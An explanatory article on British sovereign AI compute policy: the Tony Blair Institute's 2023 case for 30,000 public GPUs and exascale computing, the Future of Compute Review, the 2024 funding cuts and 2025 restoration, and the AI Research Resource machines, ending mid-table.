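# Jeegar Kakkad, the Tony Blair Institute and the case for UK sovereign compute

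## Kakkad, the Tony Blair Institute and Britain's public compute in 2023

Sovereign compute is computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) that a state can direct in its own interest. It became an active issue in British policy in 2023. In March, an official review found that the country had no public computing resource dedicated to AI. Three months later the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), a policy organisation, responded that the government's plans were far too small. Governments have since funded, cancelled and restored parts of the programme, and people still dispute whether a country of Britain's size should own such machines at all. Jeegar Kakkad worked on productivity and innovation policy at TBI and is sometimes linked to its case for more compute.

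### Kakkad and the institute

Tony Blair, British prime minister from 1997 to 2007, is TBI's executive chairman. The institute is a not-for-profit that advises political leaders on strategy, policy and delivery, according to the Asian Development Bank's profile *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*. TBI's own paper *Low and Middle Income Countries Should Treat AI as Public Infrastructure* (2026) says it draws on work with more than 40 countries. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* more bluntly calls it a "think tank and consulting firm", and reports that it had sent senior staff to work inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry responsible for AI policy. TBI's published papers were therefore only one of the ways its views reached ministers.

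When Kakkad presented a study of remote work at ESCoE, a British research centre for economic statistics, it listed him as the Tony Blair Institute's Head of Productivity & Innovation Policy. The study was the institute's *Anywhere Jobs* (2021), and TechTarget's *Jobs that can be done anywhere may end up overseas* names him as its lead author. He and his colleagues took an American database of more than 800 occupations, looked at which work activities tie a job to a place, and mapped the results onto British employment statistics. They found that roughly one job in five, about 6 million, could be done from anywhere, and that employers might therefore move those jobs abroad.

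Kakkad's name is much harder to find in the work on compute. *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023) set out TBI's main AI proposals of that year, with a foreword by Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague. Its title page lists four authors and seven contributors, but not Kakkad. For *State of Compute Access*, also from 2023, TBI commissioned the research group Omdia to audit 55 countries on 25 indicators. Kevin Luca Zandermann, a TBI manager, had a part in the work, according to his biographical page on the OECD's website.

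The Tony Blair Institute's *Accelerating the Future* (March 2024), a paper on industrial strategy, is the closest to Kakkad's own field. It describes AI as a resource "upstream" of every industry and calls for the state to invest in cloud and high-performance computing, possibly in facilities that the state and industry would build and operate together. The text does not identify its authors, so it is unconfirmed whether Kakkad contributed.

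He does appear two months later, as one of eleven contributors to the Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024), a joint report with the British AI company Faculty. Most of the report is about AI in public services, but it makes four recommendations on compute: the government should buy dedicated chips for a secure national-security model, keep negotiating favourable rates with the large cloud companies, monitor demand together with the national grid, and expand the AI Research Resource (AIRR), Britain's publicly funded group of AI supercomputers, to 30,000 chips as fast as possible. The list of contributors does not show who wrote which passage. No statement on compute under Kakkad's own name has been found, and the arguments are those of TBI and the people who signed them.

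### What compute is

The UK Government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) defined compute as processing power, memory, data storage and network, assembled at scale for tasks that everyday computers cannot handle. People who write about AI usually use the word a little more narrowly, to mean the chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that both consume.

The chips are mostly accelerators, which do a few kinds of calculation very fast. A central processing unit, the general-purpose chip in any computer, handles a wider variety of work. The most important accelerator here is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Macon-Cooney and colleagues recount that chipmakers developed it for video games and that it then proved well suited to neural networks, the type of program behind modern AI. Running a neural network mostly means multiplying big grids of numbers,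 and a GPU can do thousands of those multiplications at once.

AI developers need compute for training and inference. Training makes a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its output fits a vast body of examples. For a large model, this is a single calculation that occupies thousands of linked accelerators for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. Each answer takes little compute, but the total grows with the number of users, and the work can be spread over many sites.

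The Tony Blair Institute's own costings show that running AI tools can cost far more than building models. In 2024 the institute and Faculty estimated that building and maintaining a bespoke language model for national security would cost £70 million over five years, and that adapting an existing model to British law would cost £2.5 million. They put the compute to operate AI tools across the public sector at £4.7 billion over a similar period, about 65 times as much as the two models together. These are rough figures, and the £70 million estimate came with a warning of "a high degree of uncertainty". The gap matters for the argument about ownership because a good case for a public machine on which researchers train models does not settle who should supply the much larger capacity that everyday use requires.

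### Chips, calculations and megawatts

Anyone who follows the British debate will meet compute in three different units, often within the same article.

The simplest measure is the number of chips, as in the 30,000 GPUs above. The count is easy to picture and put in a budget, but it doesn't show the chips' age or model, and a new chip can be several times as fast as one a few years older.

Computer scientists prefer to measure computing speed in floating-point operations per second, or "flops". A good smartphone in 2023 managed about 10<sup>12</sup> flops. A petaflop machine manages 10<sup>15</sup> and an exascale machine 10<sup>18</sup>, a billion billion. A computer's speed also depends on precision, the number of binary digits (bits) it uses to store each number. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant decimal digits and a 16-bit number only about three. Climate simulations need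 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors pile up over millions of steps. Neural networks work well with 16-bit numbers, and the same chip can do far more 16-bit calculations per second than 64-bit ones.

The UK Government review gives two very different speeds for Leonardo, a European supercomputer in Italy. Its table of the world's most powerful systems lists Leonardo at 175 petaflops, about a sixth of exascale, while an earlier passage on AI credits it with "10 exaflops of AI performance", which is 57 times as much. The review does not state the precision behind either number. The first comes from the Top500, a ranking that uses a 64-bit test, whereas "AI performance" conventionally refers to 16-bit or shorter arithmetic. Precision may not account for the whole gap, because the Top500 figure is a speed the machine actually achieved and makers tend to quote AI figures as theoretical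 maximums. A figure in "AI exaflops" is therefore not comparable with the speed of the exascale machine that British scientists were asking for.

The word "flops" can also mislead because it measures operations per second, while a training run needs a total number of operations. If a model takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, a computer that sustains 10<sup>18</sup> a second finishes in 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or 116 days. A computer a tenth as fast needs more than three years, by which time the model is out of date. Researchers therefore want many accelerators in one place, and several small university clusters are no substitute.

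Property developers and energy companies measure data centres in megawatts, the electrical power a site can draw. This unit has become more common as the grid has become the bottleneck, but it is the least precise of the three. London Business School's *AI infrastructure* compares 50 gigawatts (50,000 megawatts) of contracted British data-centre demand with a peak grid capacity of about 45. The grid operator's modelling, which the Tony Blair Institute and Faculty cite, puts the consumption of all British data centres at 4,800 gigawatt-hours in 2023 and 17,600 in 2029, an average draw of roughly 0.55 gigawatts rising to 2. Contracted demand is about 25 times that 2029 forecast, so a figure in megawatts may describe running machines, a grid connection or a data centre that a developer only hopes to build.

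### What makes compute "sovereign"

The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford drew up for the government, has the clearest official scheme. Published in January 2025, it sorts compute into tiers by who controls it and where it is located. Sovereign compute is capacity that the public sector owns or allocates, so that the state can use it for national priorities at short notice. Domestic compute is in Britain, but private companies own and operate it. International compute is abroad, and Britain reaches it through agreements with partner countries. The Plan expected the sovereign tier to be the smallest.

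The UK Government adopted parts of this in July 2025. Its *UK Compute Roadmap* guaranteed dedicated compute to two public bodies, the Sovereign AI Unit and the AI Security Institute, and proposed sharing research machines with "like-minded countries".

Other writers use "sovereign" differently. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute and Faculty distinguished "sovereign AI", meaning ownership of a model from end to end, from "sovereign AI capability", meaning a degree of control and confidence that suits the task. The second allows a government to buy parts of the system from trusted outside suppliers. A year later TBI's emphasis had shifted to the supply of resources. Sifted's *UK needs ‘urgent’ AI overhaul to compete, Blair Institute warns* (2025) reported that the institute wanted an overhaul of planning, infrastructure and energy so that Britain would not come to depend on foreign countries.

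These definitions give different answers in ordinary cases. If an American company owns a data centre in Wales and has a contract to run a British ministry's AI tools there, the data centre is domestic in the Action Plan's terms. By TBI's 2024 test, it could well count towards a sovereign capability, provided the ministry trusts the supplier and the work is not too sensitive. The Plan would class a supercomputer that the British state owns outright as sovereign even if it uses American chips, though another government could still hold up the next delivery of processors. Much of the later dispute over "sovereign compute" is between people who have different cases in mind.

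### The Future of Compute Review

The government commissioned its review in 2022, before any of this vocabulary had settled. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, led a panel of five from universities and industry. They reported on 6 March 2023 and made ten recommendations.

They argued that Britain had fallen behind in supercomputing. In 2005 it was level with Japan and behind only the United States. By November 2022 it ranked tenth, with 1.3% of global capacity and no machine in the world's top 25.

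| System | Location | Speed (petaflops) | World rank, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | United States | 1,102 | 1 |
| Fugaku | Japan | 442 | 2 |
| LUMI | Finland | 309 | 3 |
| Leonardo | Italy | 175 | 4 |
| Summit | United States | 149 | 5 |
| ARCHER2 | United Kingdom | 20 | 28 |

The position was worse for AI. Canada was paying for hundreds of top-grade GPUs at each of its three national AI institutes, and France had added accelerators to a national machine. Britain had a limited number of accelerators spread across its national systems and no public resource dedicated to AI. British researchers had access to the European supercomputer LUMI, but would have no direct access to later European Union machines such as Jupiter, the bloc's first exascale system.

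Speakers have quoted the 1.3% figure for years, but it needs some care. The panel ranked countries by Top500 speeds, and the share appears to be based on the same list. If so, it measures scientific supercomputers at 64-bit precision and leaves out most of the commercial cloud, where companies were already training the largest AI models. The figure is weak evidence about the AI capacity that a British firm could rent, though it is good evidence that British public science had fallen behind.

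The panel used the pandemic to show what a more powerful computer makes possible. ARCHER, Britain's most powerful public system in 2020, could model only parts of the coronavirus, which slowed the search for binding sites that vaccine developers needed. Japanese researchers used Fugaku, which was about 100 times as powerful, to simulate how droplets carry the virus from person to person. Their results influenced many governments' policies on face masks.

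The economic evidence is thinner. The UK Government review cites three appraisals of earlier investments, with benefits of between 6.5 and 19.5 times the cost. All three are forecasts, and the two largest concern machines for research computing and weather prediction. Nvidia's Cambridge-1 is the only one of the three machines built mainly for AI. The review reports a ratio of 12.1 for it, but the figures given, $825 million of potential value and a cost of $100 million, produce a ratio of about 8.3. The appraisals may show that public supercomputers pay for themselves, but they are weaker evidence that an AI cluster would.

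Growing demand for compute was easier to demonstrate. The fastest supercomputer had become 626 times as fast since 2010, while the compute behind the largest AI models had, by the panel's account, grown ten billion times. Elsewhere the panel wrote that compute use at the frontier doubles every six months, which is about a millionfold increase over a decade. The two growth rates disagree, but both suggest that AI was outgrowing the machines governments normally buy and that any fixed number of chips would soon look small.

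The panel asked for an exascale computer, mainly for simulation but with room for AI. It would be built in phases, with work starting in 2023 and full capacity following in 2026. Separately, the panel wanted the government to set up the AI Research Resource by the summer of 2023. Tech Monitor reported that the panel wanted this resource to have 3,000 top-specification accelerators before the end of that year. The panel also asked for a published strategy, a national body to coordinate spending from 2024, and programmes for skills and security, and it urged ministers to treat its ten recommendations as a single package. In June Blair and Hague called for ten times the planned increase in capacity, and for exascale computing within a year.

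## TBI's argument for a large public GPU cluster and an exascale machine

In June 2023, Blair and Hague called for ten times the planned capacity, revising a position they had taken four months earlier. They had published their first joint report, *A New National Purpose: Innovation Can Power the Future of Britain*, in February, less than two weeks before the Future of Compute panel reported. It was mostly about how the state should use technology, and compute was a small part of it.

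### From sovereign models to 30,000 chips

The main AI proposal in February was for "sovereign general-purpose AI systems", models like ChatGPT that the government would control and use throughout the public services. Blair and Hague wanted a consortium of British AI firms to supply the first ones under contract, and a new public laboratory, modelled on OpenAI and Google's London-based DeepMind, to give the state its own expertise. To support this, supercomputers would give university and public-sector researchers enough computing power for AI work, with part of it reserved for the government to train its own language models. Departments would bid for time, and an expert board would choose between them. Blair and Hague did not specify a number of chips, but they urged ministers to carry out in full the recommendations that the panel had yet to publish.

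TBI's staff thought the recommendations were too small and too slow. In June Macon-Cooney and colleagues proposed 30,000 accelerators for the AIRR instead of 3,000, with regular reviews to raise the number. They wanted exascale capacity within a year instead of by 2026, "renting compute time if necessary". They now put less emphasis on sovereign models for public services and wanted the compute chiefly for researchers and startups, who would also get cloud credits and access to existing frontier models.

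The Tony Blair Institute repeated the figure of 30,000 in December 2023, as an example of the national clusters that advanced countries should set up with AI companies, and again in its May 2024 report with Faculty. Its March 2024 paper on industrial strategy has no chip numbers or sums of money. The paper starts from the "productivity J-curve", the idea that a new technology lowers productivity at first, because only a handful of firms benefit, and raises it once everyone else catches up. TBI argued that government should shorten the dip, and to do this it wanted computing infrastructure that businesses across the country could afford.

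One scheme in that paper would give 100 small firms in each of several cities up to three months of free computing power and AI models from Google, OpenAI and Facebook. A year earlier Blair and Hague had warned against depending entirely on outside providers, but American companies were evidently the quickest way to get AI into British firms.

### The case for building, step by step

In these papers, TBI argues that compute drives progress in AI, and that a state with little of it cannot do frontier research and therefore cannot judge the models it has to regulate. Such a state would end up relying on a few foreign companies for both the technology and advice about it, which would put its security and economy at risk. TBI concludes that the state must build a large enough machine itself, because no university or startup can afford one.

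The claim about progress has the best support. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wrote that the main driver of cutting-edge capability was the growing amount of compute used in training runs. They estimated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, took about 200 times as much compute as AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They used the same six-month doubling time as the panel, though they did not expect the trend to hold fully. They also accepted that better algorithms matter.

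Their report also includes examples that fit its argument poorly. EleutherAI, a group that develops open-source models, and Mila, a publicly funded institute in Montreal, had achieved a lot on small budgets. Researchers at Stanford had used Meta's leaked LLaMA model to make something comparable to the older GPT-3 for $600, which was only possible because Meta had already paid to train LLaMA. Compute is decisive for training the largest models but matters much less for adapting or studying them.

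Macon-Cooney and colleagues argued that a government "cannot effectively regulate something it neither understands nor can predict", and complained that official advisers had overlooked large language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines. But those advisers could have read the published research without a supercomputer, so the complaint is mostly about people rather than compute. Testing a finished model also takes far less compute than training one. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* that a public computing resource is valuable partly because it lets academics scrutinise frontier models, but that access to the models companies have already built may achieve this more directly. TBI adopted their suggestion that the AIRR should provide such access.

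A narrower argument for the cluster holds up better. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted the state to fund types of AI that companies had neglected, especially algorithms whose workings people can interpret. Nobody can find out whether such an algorithm still performs well at a large scale without training it at that scale, which is a real reason for public researchers to have a big cluster. The UK Government review also found that the regional facilities with accelerators were full or under-resourced, but it had only anecdotal evidence that this shortage was preventing breakthroughs or driving researchers abroad.

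Times Higher Education reported an analysis in which American-owned DeepMind accounted for the vast majority of the top AI papers by British-based researchers in 2020. Macon-Cooney and colleagues called this overdependence on a single firm. They also worried that companies in control of advanced AI could become more powerful than the state. Neither of the 2023 Blair and Hague reports, though, describes how a supplier might harm Britain or estimates how likely that is. A public cluster would reduce the state's reliance on cloud companies but leave it just as reliant on imported chips. TBI partly conceded this when it doubted the wisdom of importing ever more high-performance processors and asked for an outside study of semiconductor strategy within six months.

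The everyday problems of dependence are easier to document. According to the UK Government review, almost all AI users were on the commercial cloud, and some of the people it consulted complained of lock-in and high charges for moving their data out. A competition regulator might deal with these problems without the state owning any GPUs.

TBI's argument is weakest in its conclusion that the state must build its own machines. If leading-edge machines cost too much for any one university, that is a good reason to spend public money, but the money could equally go on renting. Macon-Cooney and colleagues allowed for renting in their exascale proposal. In another chapter, they warned officials against buying rather than renting just to save money, because AI changes so fast that flexibility is worth paying for. They did not apply this warning to the 30,000 chips, which would be several generations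 old within a decade. Ownership may still be cheaper for a machine that runs day and night, and it gives the state control at short notice, but TBI did not compare the costs.

### Where the number came from

Macon-Cooney and colleagues dismissed the panel's 3,000 accelerators as "a mere ten per cent of what OpenAI used to train one model". They gave no source, but the comparison implies that OpenAI used about 30,000. They recommended the same number, so their target was in effect the size of one company's cluster from 2022.

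OpenAI has not published the number, but a rough check is possible. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Nvidia rates the A100, the standard AI chip in 2022, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and its successor, the H100, at a little over three times that. If a training run achieves a third of the rated speed, which is typical, GPT-4 would take this long:

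| Size of cluster | With A100 chips | With H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 accelerators | about 2 years | about 8 months |
| 30,000 accelerators | about 74 days | about 23 days |

Two and a half months is a realistic length for a training run, so TBI's figure for OpenAI is plausible. But "ten per cent" understates what the panel proposed. The panel had asked for top-specification chips, which in 2023 meant H100s. Three thousand H100s do the work of about 9,500 A100s, nearly a third of OpenAI's presumed cluster. Similarly, 30,000 H100s would have given Britain about three times the capacity OpenAI had used, though TBI never said which chip it had in mind.

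The claim about exascale has a similar problem. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wrote that the planned machine would let the whole British state train roughly one GPT-4-scale model, four years after OpenAI did. A computer that sustains 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second would need 231 days to train one, and an exascale machine full of GPUs would be several times faster at the 16-bit arithmetic that neural networks use. It could probably train several such models a year if it were used for nothing else. TBI was right that it would also be needed for a lot of other work, since the panel wanted it mainly for simulation.

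The target of exascale within a year made more sense for AI than for the climate scientists and engineers who had originally asked for an exascale machine. A private buyer could move that fast. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) records that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Nvidia built the Colossus cluster in 122 days, with 2.5 times as many GPUs planned for it as in Frontier, the top American supercomputer. In Britain, according to the same publication, the queue for new grid connections stretched into the late 2030s. Renting would have avoided the queue, but the market mostly rents out clusters designed for AI, and the scientists and engineers needed a single machine that was fast at 64-bit precision.

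The compute pages of the June report contain no price. TBI thought the government's £900 million for an exascale computer was too little, and wanted extra money for science and technology on the scale of HS2, the high-speed railway. According to TBI's 2024 figures, Microsoft spent $10 billion on 462,000 GPUs of the H100 class, or about $22,000 each. At that price, 30,000 would cost about $650 million. A smaller customer buying in the shortage of 2023 would probably have paid more, and the buildings, network, electricity and staff would all be extra. Ministers could have found such a sum, but without a figure from TBI they could hardly weigh it against other spending.

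The number also became outdated quickly, as any fixed target would at that rate of growth. TBI had foreseen this and asked for regular reviews, but it was still recommending 30,000 in May 2024.

### How far behind was Britain?

TBI supported its case with international comparisons, most often citing Britain's 1.3% share of the computing power in the November 2022 Top500 list, which was less than Finland's or Italy's. The list credits each machine to the country where it is located. Finland owed its position to LUMI and Italy to Leonardo, both joint European projects. British researchers could also use LUMI.

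The long decline is harder to explain away. *To unleash Britain's potential in science and technology we need to invest*, by the trade body techUK, put Britain's 2019 share of large-scale computing at 2.0%, three-fifths lower than in 2014.

Most private AI clusters are missing from the Top500, because a company using thousands of GPUs to work on a model has little reason to interrupt them for a ranking test. The Tony Blair Institute noted in 2024 that China had also stopped declaring its new supercomputers. Since the missing machines are largely American and Chinese, Britain's true share of the world's computing power may well have been below 1.3%.

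In December 2023 the Tony Blair Institute found that Meta had bought 30 times as many H100s that year as the British government had for the AIRR. It did not give the underlying counts, but TBI's figures for the following year suggest that the biggest buyers of 2023 each took around 150,000, which would put the government's order at about 5,000. The comparison shows how small the public effort was, but Meta needs chips to run products for billions of people as well as for research, and the AIRR was a single research facility. A count of H100s also leaves out other accelerators, such as those Google designs for itself, and the capacity that British universities and companies rented. The comparison is also a weak argument for buying 30,000, since that would still have been only about a fifth of what Meta bought in one year.

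Omdia's audit of 55 countries, in the same publication, was much broader. Its 25 indicators, grouped into seven categories, included installed servers, supercomputers, cloud services, undersea cables, power cuts, software engineers and training courses. Britain did fairly well, and TBI placed it among the "established powers" with Canada, France, Germany and Japan. Britain had the best access in Europe to training in how to run such systems, and only the United States invested more in quantum computing. Its weakness was research spending, which had stagnated.

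An index of this kind measures whether a country has the conditions for large-scale computing. It does not count the AI chips available to the country's researchers, which was the shortage that the 30,000 were meant to fix. TBI also took advice on the project from a steering committee that included academics, a specialist in AI governance, and people from Oracle, Fujitsu and the British chip designer Graphcore. All three companies sell computing equipment or services and stood to gain if governments bought more compute, though that does not make the data wrong.

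For the 2024 edition, the Tony Blair Institute expanded the audit to 67 countries, dropped seven indicators and added four: growth in the number of servers, demand for AI skills, clean energy and energy independence. Countries' overall rankings are therefore not strictly comparable between the two editions. Britain still ranked third for both servers and data centres. But it had added only 127 megawatts of data-centre power in 2024, compared with 274 in Germany and 428 in India, and its number of servers had fallen by 8.2%, to 2.7 million.

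The slow building, which TBI blamed on the planning system, is good evidence that Britain was losing ground. The fall in the number of servers is weaker evidence, because data-centre owners were replacing many old machines with a few powerful ones, and TBI itself warned that server numbers were becoming a poor measure of strength. TBI argued that this consolidation did not explain Britain's fall, because Britain had a low "consolidation ratio", the forecast growth in spending on servers divided by the forecast growth in their number. Britain's ratio was 3.11, while countries such as Switzerland and Ireland had ratios above ten. But the ratio is a forecast for the next five years, so it cannot show why the number of servers had already fallen. TBI also thought consolidation probably explained Japan's loss of 200,000 servers, though Japan's ratio of 3.75 was hardly higher than Britain's.

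By then TBI was less sure that every country should try to own its compute. It criticised "narratives of sovereign compute" for neglecting cooperation, and suggested that some countries might find it illogical to pay for systems that would always be second-best. *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) says that only a handful of countries can obtain the resources needed to lead in AI.

### The safety conditions

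Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted to attach conditions to the use of compute. Many of these came from Whittlestone and colleagues, five researchers at British policy centres and OpenAI who had criticised the Future of Compute panel. The panel had acknowledged in one short paragraph that compute-intensive AI poses new risks but recommended nothing practical, which the five saw as a missed opportunity. They argued that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it is concentrated in a few places, easy to measure and hard to copy. Rules that apply only to very large amounts of compute would affect only a few companies at the frontier. GovAI, a research centre where two of the five worked, had already pressed the panel to encourage "structured access", under which people can use and study a model in controlled ways.

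TBI took over three controls along with the idea of access to existing models:

- Users of the AIRR who want more compute would have to accept more outside scrutiny and show that they will use it responsibly.
- Compute providers would check who their largest AI customers are, as banks must do to prevent money laundering. They might compare them with blacklists or look into the risk of human-rights abuses.
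- AI developers would report training runs above a threshold, for example the compute used for GPT-4.

Whittlestone and colleagues had raised the possibility of licences for the largest training runs. TBI left this out and added a reporting duty for providers that help to run models on a large scale. It also attributed the passage on customer checks to four organisations, including OpenAI, although the response by Whittlestone and colleagues carries a notice that it gives its authors' views, not GovAI's.

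Scrutiny of AIRR users is the easiest of these controls to impose, because the state can set the terms for using its own machine, but it would not cover companies that train models elsewhere. Customer checks and reporting would cover private data centres, though a British law could not easily bind an overseas provider. Any fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time. Macon-Cooney and colleagues expected better algorithms to get more out of the same compute, so a developer could eventually match GPT-4 with a training run too small to report.

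The most ambitious condition was a new national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel. Its staff would develop ways to test, interpret and contain advanced models, advise Britain and its partners on the state of the technology, and pursue safer kinds of AI. They would try to understand frontier AI without advancing it. If they thought superintelligent systems might be less than two years away, they could help coordinate a slowdown. TBI wanted Sentinel to become, within five years, the "brain" of an international regulator similar to the agency that inspects nuclear facilities.

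TBI named no budget for Sentinel but pointed to DeepMind's, which was about £1 billion a year before DeepMind merged with Google's other AI teams. TBI said it would be better to fund nothing than something too small to matter globally. Besides money and chips, Sentinel would need companies to hand over the models it wanted to examine. TBI hoped they would do so voluntarily, perhaps in return for public data, and thought the law might compel them if other countries agreed.

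TBI proposed taking part of the funding from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. It wanted to wind down the institute's AI work because, it argued, that work had not kept Britain at the cutting edge. Adrian Smith, the institute's director, told Times Higher Education that the comments were "ill-informed" and that TBI had not consulted widely, but he agreed that the government should spend much more on AI research.

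## What governments funded, cancelled and restored, 2023 to 2026

The government had already promised money for compute when TBI called for 30,000 accelerators in June 2023. Computing's *UK pledges £900 million towards exascale supercomputer* records that the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, committed "around £900 million" in his Budget that March, nine days after the Future of Compute panel reported. The money was for the exascale computer and the AI Research Resource that the panel wanted. An MP then asked which department would pay, and when. According to Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2023), a copy of the official record, the science minister George Freeman replied that the government would invest about £900 million "subject to business case approval" and would give details later, but he named no department or timetable.

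The AIRR still moved quickly. Ministers first set aside £100 million for it, then raised this to £300 million in November 2023 to pay for two machines, Dawn at Cambridge and the much larger Isambard-AI at Bristol. Hunt promised another £500 million for AI compute the same month. The government had already chosen the University of Edinburgh in October to host the exascale computer. The university's supercomputing centre, EPCC, ran ARCHER2, the national machine for scientific simulation. By 2024 the design for ARCHER2's successor had 24,000 GPUs, according to EPCC's director, Parsons (2025), in *National Supercomputing*.

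### The reversal of August 2024

Labour won the July 2024 election, and within weeks the new chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said her predecessors had left a £22 billion hole in the public finances. In early August the government shelved £800 million for Edinburgh and the extra £500 million for the AIRR. The earlier £300 million survived because the government had already distributed it, The Herald reported. Dawn and Isambard-AI therefore went ahead, and the cut affected the projects that would have followed them.

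The University of Edinburgh confirmed to UKTN that it had spent £31 million on facilities for the computer (*Labour shelves £1.3bn Tory-pledged AI compute projects*). John Womersley, an adviser to the university, told Times Higher Education that people there knew the project "wasn't nailed down" but thought it would probably happen.

Peter Kyle, the science secretary, said there had been nothing to cancel. Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reports that he told a House of Lords committee that November that the project "did not exist in the first place" and that nobody had shown him a single DSIT document confirming the money. He said he could cut other parts of his budget, carry on as if the money existed, or ask the Treasury for money it did not have. His junior minister Feryal Clark had put it more carefully in September, writing in a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *ICT*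 (2024) that the government had announced the project in the 2023 Budget "but no new funding was allocated for it".

The Conservatives disagreed. Andrew Griffith, their science spokesman, told the Commons that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, was going to pay. UKRI received nearly £9 billion a year, and Kyle's predecessor had written to its chief executive to say that the machine was a priority, according to Parallel Parliament's *Technology in Public Services* (2024). The party also claimed that DSIT had underspent its budget. By May 2025 Griffith's successor, Alan Mak (2025), was calling the project "fully funded".

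Clark's statement and Griffith's can both be true. Clark denied that there was any new money, and Griffith did not claim that there was. He expected UKRI to pay out of a budget that his party planned to increase. But a letter about priorities does not allocate £800 million. UKRI would have had to cut something else or wait for the increase. That increase depended on a future spending review, because the Treasury had set departmental budgets only up to March 2025. An underspend in one year would not have covered the cost of a machine that takes several years to build and run.

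No known budget document has a line for the exascale computer. Freeman's reply made the investment conditional, and Parsons's timeline shows staff still revising the business case after the Budget. The evidence therefore supports ministers' account of the money and contradicts the claim that the project was "fully funded". But Kyle exaggerated when he said the project did not exist, because it had a host, a detailed design and a business case dating back to 2019. Hunt had announced a commitment before anyone had decided how to pay for it, and Edinburgh had spent £31 million relying on it.

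### Edinburgh's second supercomputer

Ministers restored the Edinburgh project in June 2025, ten months after shelving it, with up to £750 million from that month's spending review. They called it the "next national supercomputer" and largely stopped using the word "exascale".

Less than half of the £750 million is for the computer. UKRI (2025) told suppliers in October that it expected to spend £300 million to £330 million on hardware, including VAT. UKRI will own the machine and EPCC will run it. UKRI also warned that the tender depended on DSIT and the Treasury approving a business case. Freeman had attached much the same condition in 2023, but this time a spending review had provided for the cost.

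The timetable has slipped since then. The UK Government roadmap of July 2025 gave 2027 as the opening date, and EPCC (2025) hoped for the middle of that year. UKRI planned to invite bids in February 2026 but did not do so until the end of July. At the same time it exempted the contract from the ordinary procurement rules on national security grounds (UKRI, 2026), so it no longer has to publish the notices that the Procurement Act requires. EPCC (2026) expects a supplier to be chosen in early 2027 and the service to be working in the first quarter of 2028. The building is on schedule. EPCC is enlarging a computer room from 6 to 30 megawatts, 24 of them for the supercomputer.

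ARCHER2 will close before then, in November 2026, according to EPCC. Parsons calls it inexplicable that UKRI decided to switch it off more than a year before its replacement arrives. In May 2025 he had warned of a "high risk" that Britain would have no national supercomputing service after November 2026. Scientists who need large simulations will have to use smaller British systems or apply for time abroad. They have more choice abroad than the Future of Compute panel expected, because Britain has since joined EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership.

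It is not yet clear whether the new machine will reach exascale. The Scottish Government's *CASE STUDY* says it will bring "an exascale capability to the UK for the first time". The roadmap promises only a machine that would rank among the top five of 2025, and the fifth-fastest on that June's Top500 list ran at about 0.56 exaflops. Parsons estimated that 8,000 to 12,000 new GPUs could deliver one exaflop. The hardware budget of £275 million before VAT would allow roughly £23,000 to £34,000 per GPU, including its share of the network and storage, which is tight but possible.

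Parsons wanted at least two exaflops. A machine with 10,000 faster chips can match the speed of the 24,000-GPU design, but it has less total memory, so the largest simulations may not fit. One benefit of the delay is that scientists have had time to adapt much of their software to GPUs.

### Twentyfold by 2030

In January 2025, five months after the cuts, the UK government made a larger promise for AI research. In its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, it accepted Matt Clifford's recommendation to expand sovereign compute at least twentyfold by 2030 and promised a new facility that would double the AIRR's capacity. In its July roadmap, it committed over £1 billion to the expansion, with annual spending to pass £300 million in 2029, and set a target of 420 "AI exaflops", up from 21.

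The roadmap does not give the precision behind those figures, but the 21 exaflops is consistent with 8-bit arithmetic. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each containing a GPU of the H100 generation. Nvidia rates that GPU at about 4 petaflops for 8-bit arithmetic if the program can skip half of the numbers because they are zero, which gives 21.6 exaflops for the whole machine. Its rated speed for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic is 5.4 exaflops, a quarter as much.

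By the same measure, 420 AI exaflops equals about 109,000 H100s, or fewer of a later model. Nvidia also advertises a 4-bit speed for its newer chips that is twice their 8-bit speed. Unless the government specifies the precision, it could meet much of the target by counting at a lower one.

According to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) infographic, capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaflops between 2024 and 2025. Nearly all of that rise came from Isambard-AI, which the Conservatives had funded. If ministers had counted from 2024, this one machine would have taken them halfway to a twentyfold increase, but they chose a harder starting point. Even so, the roadmap forecasts that demand for compute at the frontier of AI will grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade.

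Ministers plan to own only part of the new capacity. Their roadmap combines state supercomputers, which suit training, with rented cloud services for inference and sudden peaks in demand. They also invite private companies to help build and possibly run the machines. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from January, earmarks up to £250 million for cloud capacity and promises a sixfold increase in capacity at Cambridge by the spring. Cambridge launched that upgrade, called Zenith, in June. Dell built it with AMD chips for £36 million, according to *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026), an account by a member of the Bristol team that runs Isambard-AI.

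### How the AIRR compares with TBI's 30,000

Isambard-AI and Dawn together have 6,472 accelerators, about twice the 3,000 that the government's advisers wanted and 22% of the number TBI wanted.

A count treats all chips as equal, however. On paper, at 16-bit precision, each GPU in Isambard-AI does the work of about 3.2 A100s, the chip on which OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, and each of Dawn's Intel chips does the work of about 2.7. Converted to a common chip, the two machines look like this:

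| | Chips | Equivalent in A100s | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 17,300 | 5,448 |
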